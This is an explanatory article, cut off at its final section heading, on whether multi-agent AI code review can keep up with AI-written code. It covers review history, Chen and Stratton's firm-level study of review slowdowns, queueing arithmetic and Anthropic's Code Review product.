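# Multi-agent AI review of pull requests, and whether it can keep pace with AI-written code

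## What code review is for and how AI agents do it

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it becomes part of the shared code. For decades the reviewer was a colleague. By 2026 many companies had added AI agents as reviewers, and a few had replaced human reviewers with them. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps and can use tools, such as searching files or running tests. Companies turned to agents for review largely because agents now also write much of the code, and do so faster than people can read it. In multi-agent review, the most elaborate arrangement, several agents examine one change, and the system checks and combines their findings before posting anything.

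### One change, from writing to merge

Suppose a programmer at an online shop changes a function that looks up an item's price, so that it returns cents instead of dollars. She works on her own copy of the code, and when she finishes, her tools compute the diff, which is the set of lines the change adds, removes or alters. She then opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to bring the change into the shared codebase. GitLab, a code-hosting platform, calls it a merge request. According to the *Pull requests* documentation of GitHub, a rival platform, a PR there gathers in one place the description and discussion, the diff, the results of automated checks, and a status line that shows any approval still missing.

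Opening a pull request usually starts continuous integration (CI), the automated builds and tests that run on every proposed change. Meanwhile, a colleague reads the diff and comments on particular lines. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) studied this process at Google across nine million changes. The author responds to each comment by editing the code or replying, then uploads a new version, and the reviewer can compare any two versions side by side. When all comments are resolved, the reviewer marks the change "LGTM", for "looks good to me". More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of comments and revisions.

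At Google, a developer typically could not merge a change into the shared codebase without at least one approval. Microsoft's review tool of the period, CodeFlow, recorded who had signed off but let authors merge without approval. An organisation can therefore choose whether to require human approval, meaning a person's recorded decision that a change may go in. According to GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request*, anyone with write access can complete a merge, and teams can have the platform merge a pull request automatically once it meets every requirement.

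Suppose the shop's tests all pass because none of them covers the invoicing program, which is in another file, calls the same function and still treats the result as dollars. The reviewer sees a short, tidy diff and approves it. Invoices go out a hundred times too high, and the team reverts the change, which means undoing it after the merge. Every line in the diff did what its author intended, but the problem was in a file the diff didn't change.

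### What the reading is for

Catching mistakes like this one is the main reason programmers most often give for reviewing code. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) reports a survey of 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft, 44% of whom ranked finding defects first. Another 39% ranked improving the code's readability and consistency first. The lower-ranked reasons concern the team more than the code: passing on knowledge, keeping everyone aware of changes, and sharing responsibility so that no part of the system depends on the one person who wrote it.

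Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by subject and found that only 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 dealt with logical slips, typically simple ones such as an unconsidered corner case, and just six dealt with design problems. They favour the explanation that reviewers often did not understand the surrounding code well enough to find deeper faults; 91% of respondents said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. Comment counts are a crude measure, since a change without bugs attracts no comments about bugs, but evidence from Google points the same way. Only two of the 44 developers whom Sadowski and colleagues surveyed about a recent change said that the comments had found a bug, and an early employee recalled that the main aim of introducing review there was to make people write code that others could understand.

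This matters when judging AI reviewers, because human reviewers did less bug-finding than they believed. If an AI reviewer looks for bugs, it is still unclear who will do the other work of code review.

Code review began as a much more laborious process. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, published by Fagan at IBM in 1976, set out a procedure for four people: a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. They studied the material individually, then met while one of them paraphrased the code aloud, covering every branch of its logic. The moderator noted each error and classed it as major or minor. The team did not look for solutions in the meeting, because Fagan thought a team worked best with one objective at a time. They inspected about 150 lines of code an hour and stopped after two hours, because people found fewer errors beyond that. A full inspection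 of systems software took 90 to 100 people-hours. Fagan justified the effort on the grounds that an error found late could take 10 to 100 times as much work to fix.

Few organisations could keep that up. Open-source projects, whose members rarely met, reviewed changes by email. From the late 2000s, dedicated tools and then pull requests made these exchanges more orderly. By the time of the Google study, reviews involved no meeting and far fewer people. The median change at Google altered 24 lines, had one reviewer and completed the whole process in under four hours. Earlier research had found medians of roughly 15 to 20 hours at AMD, on Chrome OS and in three Microsoft projects.

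### Why reading used to keep up

Code review kept pace with code writing by luck, according to *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), because experienced engineers could review code faster than junior engineers could write it. The margin was comfortable at Google, where a developer typically wrote about three changes a week, reviewed four, and spent a median of 2.6 hours reviewing. Programmers also reviewed each other's code, so each new programmer who added to the queue could help clear it.

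AI authorship breaks both conditions. Osmani observes that an agent can write a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph about them, while people read no faster than before. At the pace of Fagan's inspections, four people would need nearly seven hours to review those lines. Modern review is much faster, but if Google's developers sent out four times as many changes and read them with the same care, they would spend more than ten hours a week on review instead of 2.6. An agent that opens a pull request also does not add a person who can review it.

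GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that started from an agent's draft, about six times as many as in March (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft*, 2026). Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same six months. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that AI now writes code faster than humans can review it, and vendors' measurements already show reviews slowing sharply.

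### From rule checkers to teams of agents

Static analysers have long helped with code review. They examine code without running it and flag whatever matches a prewritten rule. In 2018, Google's review tool used 110 of them and showed their results beside the human comments. The results had a "Not useful" button, and the company repaired or disabled any analyser that collected too many clicks. These checks are cheap to run and give the same answer every time. But they would probably have passed the shop's price change unless someone had written a rule about currencies, because dollars and cents are both numbers.

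A language model doesn't need the rule. Given the diff and an instruction to look for bugs, it may notice that a comment above the function still mentions dollars. But it can't inspect the invoicing file, because it has only the diff. It also tends to guess about what it can't see. When the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tried this approach, the model advised engineers to add error handling to functions that already had it, according to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026).

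An agent can search the codebase for everything that calls the changed function, open the invoicing program and find the mismatch. But *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a reviewer built by researchers at Alibaba, Nanjing University and Peking University, identifies three problems with letting a single agent explore a large codebase. Irrelevant code fills the agent's working memory, the cost rises with the size of the change, and two runs over the same pull request may produce different reviews. Splitting the change into tiny pieces for separate agents is not a solution, because no agent then examines what the change does as a whole.

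Multi-agent systems try to settle somewhere between. Their designs vary, but the work generally runs through the same steps.

An AI review starts by gathering the diff, the author's description, the project's own rules and any surrounding code that seems relevant. Some systems let a model choose the files. Li and colleagues instead use fixed rules to decide which files to review and by what criteria, so the same pull request always gets the same assignment. Each agent can then search further with a small set of tools.

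Several agents then search in parallel, and designers divide the work among them in different ways. OpenCodeReview assigns one agent to each changed file, while Anthropic's *Code Review*, a commercial product, assigns each agent a different class of problem. Both approaches increase coverage. MARS, a protocol in *Adversarial Review* (2026), instead seeks independent opinions by giving three agents the same task and keeping them from seeing one another's answers. Each agent must work out what a correct solution would do before it reads the proposed one, then vote to accept or reject it, with a confidence score and evidence.

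The next step is verification, which is meant to remove false positives, findings that are not real problems. Every false alarm wastes a person's time, and after enough of them people start to ignore the reviewer. In MARS, another agent weighs the three verdicts and, where they conflict, sides with the one based on concrete evidence. Li and colleagues give their checker the diff and the comment but withhold the exploration that led to the comment, so that the checker does not repeat the first agent's mistaken reasoning. The checker deletes only comments that the diff directly contradicts, so it would correctly keep a warning about the invoicing file but would also keep a false claim about some other distant file.

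The system then merges duplicates, since two agents may have reported the same bug in different words, and sorts the remaining findings by severity, meaning how much harm each problem would do if the change were merged as it stands. This step does not always need a model. *RepoReviewer* (2026), an experimental tool, handles it mostly with fixed logic. Finally, the system posts its findings, usually as comments on the relevant lines with a summary on top. Cloudflare's system can also approve or block the merge, while Anthropic's product does neither.

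Multi-agent review resembles Fagan's inspection more than the quick look by one colleague that replaced it. In both, several reviewers have set roles, one participant manages the rest, and errors go into a ranked written report. Fagan's method was expensive because it took days of people's time. Multi-agent review uses computing time instead, and the cost varies enormously between systems.

### Precision, recall and F1

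Researchers compare reviewers by precision, recall, and a combination of the two. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real problems. Recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer reports. If a pull request has ten real bugs and a reviewer posts eight comments, of which six each identify a different bug and two are false alarms, its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%.

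F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here that is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 67%. People use the harmonic mean because it is low when either value is low. A reviewer that found all ten bugs by posting a hundred comments would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average of those is 55%, but the F1 is 18%.

F1 counts a misspelt label and a hole in the payment system equally unless the testers weight findings by severity. It also depends on recall, which requires a list of the problems actually present, which nobody has outside a test. Li and colleagues tested their system on 200 real pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified comments. Its best result, on a variant of F1, was 25.1%, compared with 11.6% for the same model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Both scores are far below the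 67% in the worked example, which only illustrates the arithmetic.

### What "keeping pace" could mean

AI agents do not tire, and a company can run more of them, so whether they can review every change depends on the price of each review and how long an author must wait for it.

Reading all the code is of little use if the reviewer misses the invoice bug. The usefulness of AI review depends on how many of the serious faults it catches, whether false alarms stay few enough for people to keep paying attention, and whether a model can spot the kinds of mistakes that models make.

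Code review also helps people understand and control what ships, and even a reviewer that catches every defect may not do that. In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Monperrus argues that agents can serve this purpose too, by writing explanations and summaries at merge time while people decide only the risky or novel cases. Osmani points out that teams used to learn how their system fitted together as a side effect of reading one another's diffs. Agents could supply explanations instead, but it is not obvious that anyone will read them.

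## How AI coding agents overloaded reviewers at 655 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), by two Harvard University economists, is one of the largest studies of how AI agents affect code review. It tracked hundreds of companies before and after they adopted AI coding tools. With agents, the companies wrote far more code and finished a little more software, but each pull request took much longer to get through review.

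The paper first appeared in January 2026, and its figures have since changed. The 14 November version covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same count. Woodruff (2026) sets out the November version's main estimates in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

### Comparing early and late adopters

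The data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. Jellyfish combines personnel records, coding activity from platforms such as GitHub, tasks from trackers such as Jira, calendar entries, and usage data from the AI tools GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The November version draws on 445 million events recorded between January 2021 and August 2026.

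These records cover each piece of work from the first saved edit to the finished task, so Chen and Stratton could check whether more code led to more software. They measured code by lines added, commits (small changes that programmers save as they go) and pull requests. They measured software mainly by Jira issues, tickets for single pieces of work that a team resolves once the work is running in the live product.

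Firms change for many reasons, so the economists compared each firm that adopted agents with firms that hadn't yet, rather than only with its own past. Suppose one firm goes from 100 pull requests a month to 150 after adopting agents, while a firm that has no agents yet goes from 100 to 115 over the same months. The economists would treat the second firm's rise of 15 as what would have happened anyway, and attribute the remaining 35 to the agents. This method is called staggered difference-in-differences. "Staggered" means that firms adopted agents at different dates, so a firm can serve as a comparison until it adopts them.

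The method works only if both groups of firms would have followed similar paths without agents. Chen and Stratton think this is reasonable because the date of adoption depends partly on how long a firm takes to gather information, get security and legal approval and run a small trial. That time varies for reasons that plausibly have nothing to do with how fast the firm is growing. Still, a firm with a big launch coming might both buy agents sooner and write more code, and the method would then attribute some of the launch's extra code to the agents.

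In an earlier analysis for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from the day a firm began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. Under a rule like this, a firm counts as an adopter even if only a few of its programmers use the tool. The economists say this is probably why their estimates of extra code are lower than those of some other studies.

### Much more code, a little more software

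Woodruff reports that adopting agents raised lines of code by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%. Resolved issues rose by 13.7%, but Chen and Stratton call that result borderline, so the true effect could be close to zero. Earlier AI assistants, which suggest code while a person types or asks questions, had almost no effect on resolved issues.

Meanwhile, the time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews then took 58.5% longer. These three estimates presumably come from slightly different sets of pull requests, since a total cannot rise by a smaller percentage than both of its parts. Reviewers also left 38.6% more comments on each change.

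Nearly all of these effects are larger than in the 4 August version. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes the news site Ars Technica, gives the August figures on code review.

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms studied | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
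| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The two review times are not strictly comparable, because the August measure ran until the merge and the November one until approval. The change in output matters more. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise in resolved issues of more than 12%, but their November estimate is above 12%. The headline that agents produce more code but no more software now looks too strong. The newer data include five more months of agent use but also a different set of firms, so it is hard to tell whether the higher estimate reflects better agents, firms learning to use them, or the change in sample.

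Counting issues could understate progress if agents let teams take on bigger ones. In the August version, Chen and Stratton tested this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time did not change.

Companies that pay Jellyfish to measure their engineers may not be typical, but a study of developers on GitHub found a similar drop-off. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates that AI tools raised software releases by about 30%, a small fraction of the rise in commits. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

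Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra AI work would be useless without extra human work. At 0.25, doubling the AI's contribution while human effort stays fixed raises output by only about 21%, if the standard formula gives both inputs equal weight.

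### Why faster coding moves people into review

Chen and Stratton explain their results with a model of software production in which coding produces drafts and review turns them into finished software. AI changes both the number of drafts an hour of coding produces and their quality.

A hypothetical team of eight coders and two reviewers shows how this can hold output back. Each coder writes one draft a day and each reviewer clears four, so the team finishes eight changes a day. If agents double each coder's output and nobody changes jobs, sixteen drafts arrive every day, but the reviewers still clear only eight. If the team instead shifts some coding time to review, so that 6.7 people's time goes to coding and 3.3 to review, it finishes about 13.3 changes a day. That is a 67% gain from coding that is 100% faster.

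Now suppose the drafts are also worse, so a reviewer clears only three a day. The best split becomes six coders and four reviewers, who finish twelve changes a day, 50% more than the team did before it had agents. However fast coding gets, the team can't finish more than thirty changes a day, because that is all ten people could clear if they only reviewed.

Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%, according to Woodruff. The August version of their paper found no significant effect on employment, which suggests that firms mostly gave existing staff different work. That result is much less certain for engineers than for total employment, because the estimate for engineers was too noisy to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

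Review is only part of the work that agents don't speed up. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of software development. The rest is review, working out requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation. If writing and testing code took no time and everything else took as long as before, the same people would finish only 33% to 54% more work. The paper connects this to Goldratt's theory of constraints, a management theory which holds that speeding up one step does not raise total output if the bottleneck is somewhere else.

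### A queue near its limit

Long delays can build up even when reviewers have time to spare, because pull requests do not arrive evenly. A reviewer with nothing to do in the morning cannot use those hours to review six pull requests that arrive together in the afternoon.

Suppose one reviewer takes pull requests in order, they arrive at random, and some take much longer to review than others. Queueing theory then gives the average time from opening to the end of review, in days, as *W* = 1/(*c* − *a*), where *a* is the average number of arrivals per day and *c* is the average number the reviewer can handle per day. A new pull request has an average of *aW* others ahead of it, because that is how many arrive during the time each one stays. Each of them, like the new one, takes an average of 1/*c* of a day to review, so *W* = (*aW* + 1)/*c*, which rearranges to the formula above.

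Suppose the reviewer can handle 8 pull requests a day and receives 5. The average time is 1/(8 − 5), or 0.33 days, which is 2 hours 40 minutes of an eight-hour working day. If arrivals rise by 35.7%, as they did at the firms in the November version, the reviewer receives about 6.8 a day and the average time rises to 0.82 days, or about six and a half hours. Authors then wait almost two and a half times as long on average, even though the reviewer is still idle for 15% of the day.

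For a reviewer who began with 6 pull requests a day, the same increase brings 8.1 a day, which is above the limit of 8, so the queue keeps growing. After 250 working days, about 35 pull requests are waiting.

Worse drafts lengthen the queue just as more drafts do, because each one takes longer to review. At 6.8 arrivals a day, making every review 10% longer increases the average time from 0.82 days to about two days. If every review takes 20% longer, drafts arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, and the queue keeps growing.

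A team in this position can add reviewers, read less carefully or let fewer changes in. Pi, a software project described in *The Final Bottleneck*, takes the last approach by automatically closing pull requests unless they come from trusted people. Woodruff instead proposes that programmers restrain themselves by generating half as much code, capping the size of each change, and reading what the agent wrote before asking anyone else to.

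### More pull requests, or worse ones?

A company can fix slow reviews by adding reviewers if the only cause is a larger number of pull requests. If each pull request has become harder to review, the company would do better to improve the code before it reaches reviewers.

Pull requests became only slightly bigger. Lines of code rose by 44% and the number of pull requests by 35.7%, which implies about 6% more lines in each, though this figure is rough because it divides one average by another. But the share of pull requests on which a reviewer requested changes nearly doubled, according to the August version.

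The labour estimates also suggest that each review became harder. Review labour rose by 43.4%, more than the rise in pull requests. In the queue example, that much extra capacity would let the team handle 11.5 pull requests a day, and the average time would fall to 0.21 days, less than before the agents arrived. But at the firms, the time to approval rose by more than half. Either each pull request took more of the reviewers' time, or the extra labour did not go where it was needed.

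The second possibility is real. People who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews, and Woodruff concludes that a company cannot solve the problem just by hiring, because its review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system. For example, ten new reviewers would do little to shorten a queue of changes to a payment module that only two people understand.

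The 38.6% rise in comments on each pull request is weaker evidence of poor drafts than it appears, because AI tools may account for most of it. They wrote 23.3% of all review comments by March 2026, according to the account that Slashdot quotes. If the rise includes AI comments, and AI wrote hardly any before, people left only about 6% more comments on each pull request.

Stricter rules could also slow reviews even if the drafts were no worse. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed said that AI-generated commits had caused outages, and that the company then required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. The resulting delay is still an effect of adopting agents, so it belongs in the overall estimate, but better drafts would not remove it until the company relaxed the rule. A single interview doesn't show how many of the 655 firms did something similar.

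*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) offers some evidence against the idea that agents write poor code. It compares pull requests from five coding agents with human ones in popular repositories. The agents' code needed no more follow-up work per line than human code, and "security smells" (patterns that may point to a vulnerability) were no more common in it. The paper suggests that agents may write conservative code, or that people may give them small, well-defined tasks. However, follow-up work happens after the merge, when reviewers have already had a chance to correct or reject the draft, so the results could reflect careful review of bad drafts as well as good drafts.

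The differences between agents were larger than the difference between agents and people. The odds of a team reverting a change were half the baseline for the best agent and 31% above it for the worst. Pull requests from Claude Code were about eight times the median size of the others and waited longer for a first review. A firm's choice of agent may therefore determine whether its reviewers struggle mainly with the number of changes, their size or their quality.

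The extra pull requests add to the load, but they do not explain why reviewers send so many more back for revision. Reviewers are asking for more on each change. The data do not show how much of that comes from worse drafts and how much from higher standards.

### Slow review as a safeguard

Two days before publishing an account of the November version, Woodruff had argued that most teams facing large amounts of AI code end up rubber-stamping it and shipping code that breaks more often. Woodruff publicly retracted that claim because of the new figures. Reviews had become longer, and reviewers were commenting more. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, and the estimate pointed to a slight fall.

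Woodruff now sees the review bottleneck as a safeguard that is working under a heavy load. Pull requests rose by 35.7%, finished work rose by much less, and users did not report more bugs. On this view, finished work lagged because reviewers caught faults and sent the code back, and a company that removed the delay would ship those faults.

The longer reviews are evidence against widespread rubber-stamping, since approving a pull request without reading it should take less time. But the gap between pull requests and finished issues can have other causes. Some of the extra pull requests may still be waiting, some may be abandoned experiments, and some may split one issue into several smaller changes. A request for changes also does not always mean that the reviewer found a fault, since most of the comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified were about something else.

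The evidence on bugs is also limited. As Woodruff acknowledges, a bug report in Jira is very different from a production outage, and the paper has no data on incidents. Firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, so review may have worked better there. Bugs can also take months to surface, and the data stop in August 2026, when some of the code was only weeks old. The figures support only the claim that reviewers at these firms responded to the extra code by doing more work on each change, and that reported bugs did not rise.

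### Two simulations to 2031

Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate the next five years. If review stays at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off, as the team of ten's output does once everyone is reviewing. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Woodruff reports these figures, which work out to roughly 10% and 35% growth a year.

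Neither figure is a reliable forecast, because both depend on how fast AI coding improves, and the estimated effect of agents on lines of code rose from 30% to 44% between two versions of the paper three months apart. Comparing the two cases is more useful than looking at either figure alone, because it shows how much output a firm would lose to slow review. Under the model's assumptions, a firm whose reviews kept up with its coding would produce 2.8 times as much software in 2031 as one whose reviews did not.

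Woodruff worries about what executives will do with such a number. They could make review faster with smaller changes, better tests and tools that help people understand a diff. Or they could let more changes through automatically, have one model approve another's work, and set targets for time to merge. Both approaches shorten the time to approval, so a manager who watches only that measure cannot tell whether anyone still understands the changes.

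That argument assumes that a model's approval is worth less than a person's, which is an empirical question. Demirer and colleagues are more hopeful about automation: they expect AI to ease the human bottlenecks as it improves, according to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

The Harvard data cannot show whether AI review can keep pace with AI-written code, because the firms made little use of AI review. In the November version, 79.1% of them had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. By March 2026, AI accounted for just 10.8% of pull requests in the review data, according to the August figures that Slashdot quotes. The slowdown therefore happened at firms where most changes never went through an AI reviewer.

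## Anthropic's Code Review: a team of agents on every pull request

Anthropic began selling Code Review, part of its coding agent Claude Code, on 9 March 2026. By then it was already running an AI reviewer on nearly all of its own pull requests. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per Anthropic engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Customers reported the same problem. Their developers were short of time and skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them carefully.

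A tripling is far above the 44% rise in lines of code that Chen and Stratton estimated for firms that adopted agents. Anthropic's engineers build the coding agent and probably use it more than most, and the company did not define "code output". Still, the increase makes the bottleneck easy to believe. If pull requests also tripled, the reviewer in the earlier queue example, who could handle 8 a day, would receive 15 instead of 5.

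### How a review runs

A company turns on Code Review by connecting its GitHub account and choosing which repositories (stored codebases) Claude should review. Under the usual settings, opening a pull request then starts a review. The agents run on Anthropic's servers, and each looks for a different class of problem: logic errors, security vulnerabilities, mishandled edge cases, or regressions (features that used to work and no longer do).

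In the online shop's case, one agent might report the invoice bug and another that the price function crashes when an item has no price. A verification step then checks both claims against what the code does. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes this step as adversarial, which suggests that the checker tries to prove each finding wrong. If the shop's database never accepts an item without a price, the second report fails the check and nobody sees it.

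The system next removes duplicates and gives each remaining finding one of three labels. "Important" means a bug that the author should fix before merging, "Nit" means a minor issue, and "Pre-existing" means a bug that was in the codebase before this change. The invoice bug would be Important. Claude posts each finding as a comment on the relevant line and adds a summary of the whole review. The author can expand each comment to read why Claude flagged the problem and how it checked.

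The reviewer does not respond to replies, though, so the author must either change the code or close the comment thread.

Large or complex changes get more agents and a more thorough review, while trivial ones get a light one. The average review took about 20 minutes at launch, and Anthropic still gave that figure in its October documentation. The figure may be out of date, because *Anthropic's code review push looks useful* (claudenews, 2026), a comment on a press report from the same month, mentions six to ten minutes. Companies can now also choose a Quick, Standard or Deep review for each repository, according to *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026).

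Both times are short compared with the hours a pull request often waits for a human reviewer, and reviews of different pull requests can run in parallel.

### Rules for each repository

A team can adjust the reviewer with REVIEW.md, a file written in ordinary language and stored with the code. The team can use it to redefine what counts as Important, list folders to skip, or add a check such as "new API routes must have an integration test". It can also require stronger evidence for the reviewer's claims. In Anthropic's example, any claim about how the code behaves must cite a specific file and line, because agents sometimes guess what a function does from its name.

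Claude also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of general project instructions that it uses when writing code. It reports new violations of those instructions as Nits. If a change makes one of the instructions outdated, Claude reports that too.

Adding instructions to REVIEW.md dilutes the ones that matter most. Anthropic seems to have reduced the file's authority. In August, every agent received it as its highest-priority instructions. By October, according to Anthropic, the agents that find and verify problems received it alongside the default guidance, and the agents that rank findings consulted it before deciding how severe each finding was.

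The documentation lists "machine-authored branches" among common candidates for skipping, along with generated files and copies of outside libraries. The phrase presumably refers to routine updates by simple bots. If a team also skipped everything an AI agent wrote, it would exempt much of the code that made the reviewer necessary.

### The reviewer does not approve

At launch, Anthropic said that Code Review would not approve pull requests and that approval was "still a human call". The product does not block them either. Each review appears on GitHub beside the automated test results, but its result is always "neutral", so GitHub allows the merge even if Claude has found a serious bug. A team that wants to block these merges can write a CI step that reads the number of Important findings and stops the merge if there are any.

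A review that crashes or times out also ends with a neutral result, so a team can merge a pull request without any AI review if nobody notices the error message.

Since a person still has to approve each change, Code Review shortens the queue only if it saves that person time. In the earlier example, a reviewer receives 6.8 pull requests a day and can handle 8. If Claude's findings led authors to fix faults before the human review, and the reviewer could then handle 9 a day, the average time would fall from 0.82 days to about 0.45. If considering Claude's comments instead made every human review 10% longer, the average time would rise to about two days. The launch announcement has no figures showing whether human reviews at Anthropic became shorter or longer.

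The company has since moved further from requiring human approval. On 23 November 2026 it introduced Claude Ship, which combines Code Review with two new agents in beta. PR Steward fixes problems found by reviewers or tests, and Claude Approvals can approve a pull request where the team's written policy allows. According to Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, the policy can require a person for sensitive code and set how many people must approve each change and whether the author counts as one of them. Anthropic recommends that most customers start in a mode where Claude posts its decision but approves nothing, so they can compare its decisions with their own reviewers' decisions.

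Code Review still only advises on pull requests, but Anthropic now also sells a product that can approve them. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Anthropic's own Claude Code team was already trying to cut human review time as far as it could without increasing reverts or incidents.

### Two bugs outside the reader's attention

Anthropic illustrated the launch with two bugs that people could easily have missed. The first was in a one-line change to one of its own production services. It looked like a routine change that would normally get quick approval, but it would have broken authentication, the step that checks who a user is. Claude marked it as critical, and the engineer fixed it before the merge and later said they would not have caught it alone.

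The failure was hard to spot but easy for a person to confirm once pointed out, which is the best situation for an AI reviewer. It also shows the danger of basing review effort on the size of a change, because a one-line change is an obvious candidate for a light review, and this one could have locked users out of a service.

The second bug was in TrueNAS, open-source software for storage servers. Its developers were reorganising the encryption code, and Claude found a bug in neighbouring code that was not part of the change. A mismatch between two data types was silently erasing the stored encryption keys at every synchronisation. Code Review calls this kind of bug Pre-existing. A human reviewer would have had little reason to look for it, since reviewers mainly check whether the new lines do what the author meant.

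The two examples show what the system can find, but Anthropic chose them, so they aren't evidence of how often it finds such faults. Both resemble the deeper faults that human reviewers seldom commented on in Bacchelli and Bird's study.

### What the launch figures measure

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before the company introduced Code Review to 54% afterwards. Anthropic did not define "substantive" or separate Claude's comments from people's, and Claude's presumably account for most of the increase. The increase is good evidence that many more changes now get some criticism before they are merged, but not that people read the changes more closely. People may read them less closely if they expect Claude to catch the bugs.

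The number of findings depended heavily on the size of the change.

| Lines changed | Pull requests with findings | Average findings per pull request | Average where there were any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 84% | 7.5 | about 8.9 |
| Under 50 | 31% | 0.5 | about 1.6 |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that Anthropic averaged over all pull requests, including those without findings. That must be true for small changes, because their average is 0.5 findings, and an average over only the pull requests with findings would be at least 1.

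Large changes had more findings in total but fewer per line. Changes of more than 1,000 lines averaged 7.5 findings, which is fewer than 7.5 per thousand lines, while changes of fewer than 50 lines averaged 0.5, which is more than 10 per thousand. Large changes may contain more repetitive code with little to criticise, or the agents may miss more when they have more to read. The launch figures can't rule out the second explanation, which would be bad news for teams whose coding agents open very large pull requests.

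Anthropic says engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The share that were actually incorrect could be higher, because a finding can go unrated. In the product, every comment has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, and people can press neither. Suppose Claude posts 1,000 findings and engineers rate only 100 of them, marking 9 as wrong. Then engineers have marked 0.9% of all findings as incorrect, but 9% of those they rated. The other 900 might include real bugs that the author fixed without pressing a button, false alarms that the author ignored, and comments that nobody read.

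The claim is still some evidence of quality, because irritated people are more likely to complain than satisfied people are to give praise. If half the comments had been nonsense, more than 1% would probably have drawn an objection. It makes sense to treat the figure as a low complaint rate, not as a measure of precision. claudenews goes a bit too far in treating it as little more than marketing until someone independent tests it.

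The product's dashboard has a better measure, the number of comments that Claude closed because a developer changed the code to address the problem. This count can still mislead when developers, or the agents working for them, act on every comment without checking whether it is right.

Neither number measures recall, the share of all bugs that Claude finds, because people can only press a button on the bugs it reports. If a set of changes contains 100 bugs and the reviewer reports 10 of them, every finding is correct but 90% of the bugs are missed. Anthropic warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", a warning reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026). Code may therefore still contain bugs when Claude reports no issues. Rival vendors have tested the product on changes whose bugs they already knew.

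### Bugs before style

By default, Code Review reports bugs that would break a running product and leaves out formatting preferences and missing tests. The main reason for such a rule is that an AI can write comments with little effort, but people need a lot of time to read them. If an author needs two minutes to understand and judge each comment, ten comments on each of 200 pull requests a month take up 67 hours. Posting only the one comment in ten that mattered would reduce that to less than seven hours.

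Trivial comments also change how people treat the important ones. If nine out of ten comments are about names and spacing, an author can ignore all ten and be right about nine, but will miss the invoice bug in the tenth. False alarms do the same damage, but trivial comments can be correct, so a reviewer could score 100% on precision and still train everyone to stop reading its comments.

Formatting tools can also enforce many style rules automatically, such as those on spacing, without a round of review. Anthropic suggests telling Claude to skip anything that CI already enforces, and to post at most five Nits in a review and give only a count of the rest. It also suggests a rule to stop Claude from raising new Nits after the first review, so that a one-line fix does not reach "round seven on style alone".

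Small violations do add up, however. One function that handles errors in its own way does no harm, but after several hundred of them nobody can predict how the system will behave when something fails. Nobody had a good reason to object along the way, because each one was too minor to hold up a merge. Agents may make this worse, since they often imitate the code around them and can copy a bad pattern into many files within a day. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, people also gave readable, consistent code as a main reason for review almost as often as finding defects.

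Missing tests are the clearest case. If a reviewer had asked the shop months earlier to add a test for its invoicing program, that would have prevented the bug. At the time, though, the request would have seemed fussy, because the code worked.

The default is probably right for comments on a single pull request, because a reviewer can't help fix bugs or bad habits if developers ignore it. But a team that adopts it needs another way to handle small problems. It can leave formatting to automatic tools, use REVIEW.md to promote the few conventions that prevent real harm, and clean up the rest from time to time. If the team caps Nits and never cleans up, it may not notice the problems accumulating, because most of them appear only as a number at the bottom of each summary.

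### What a month of reviews costs

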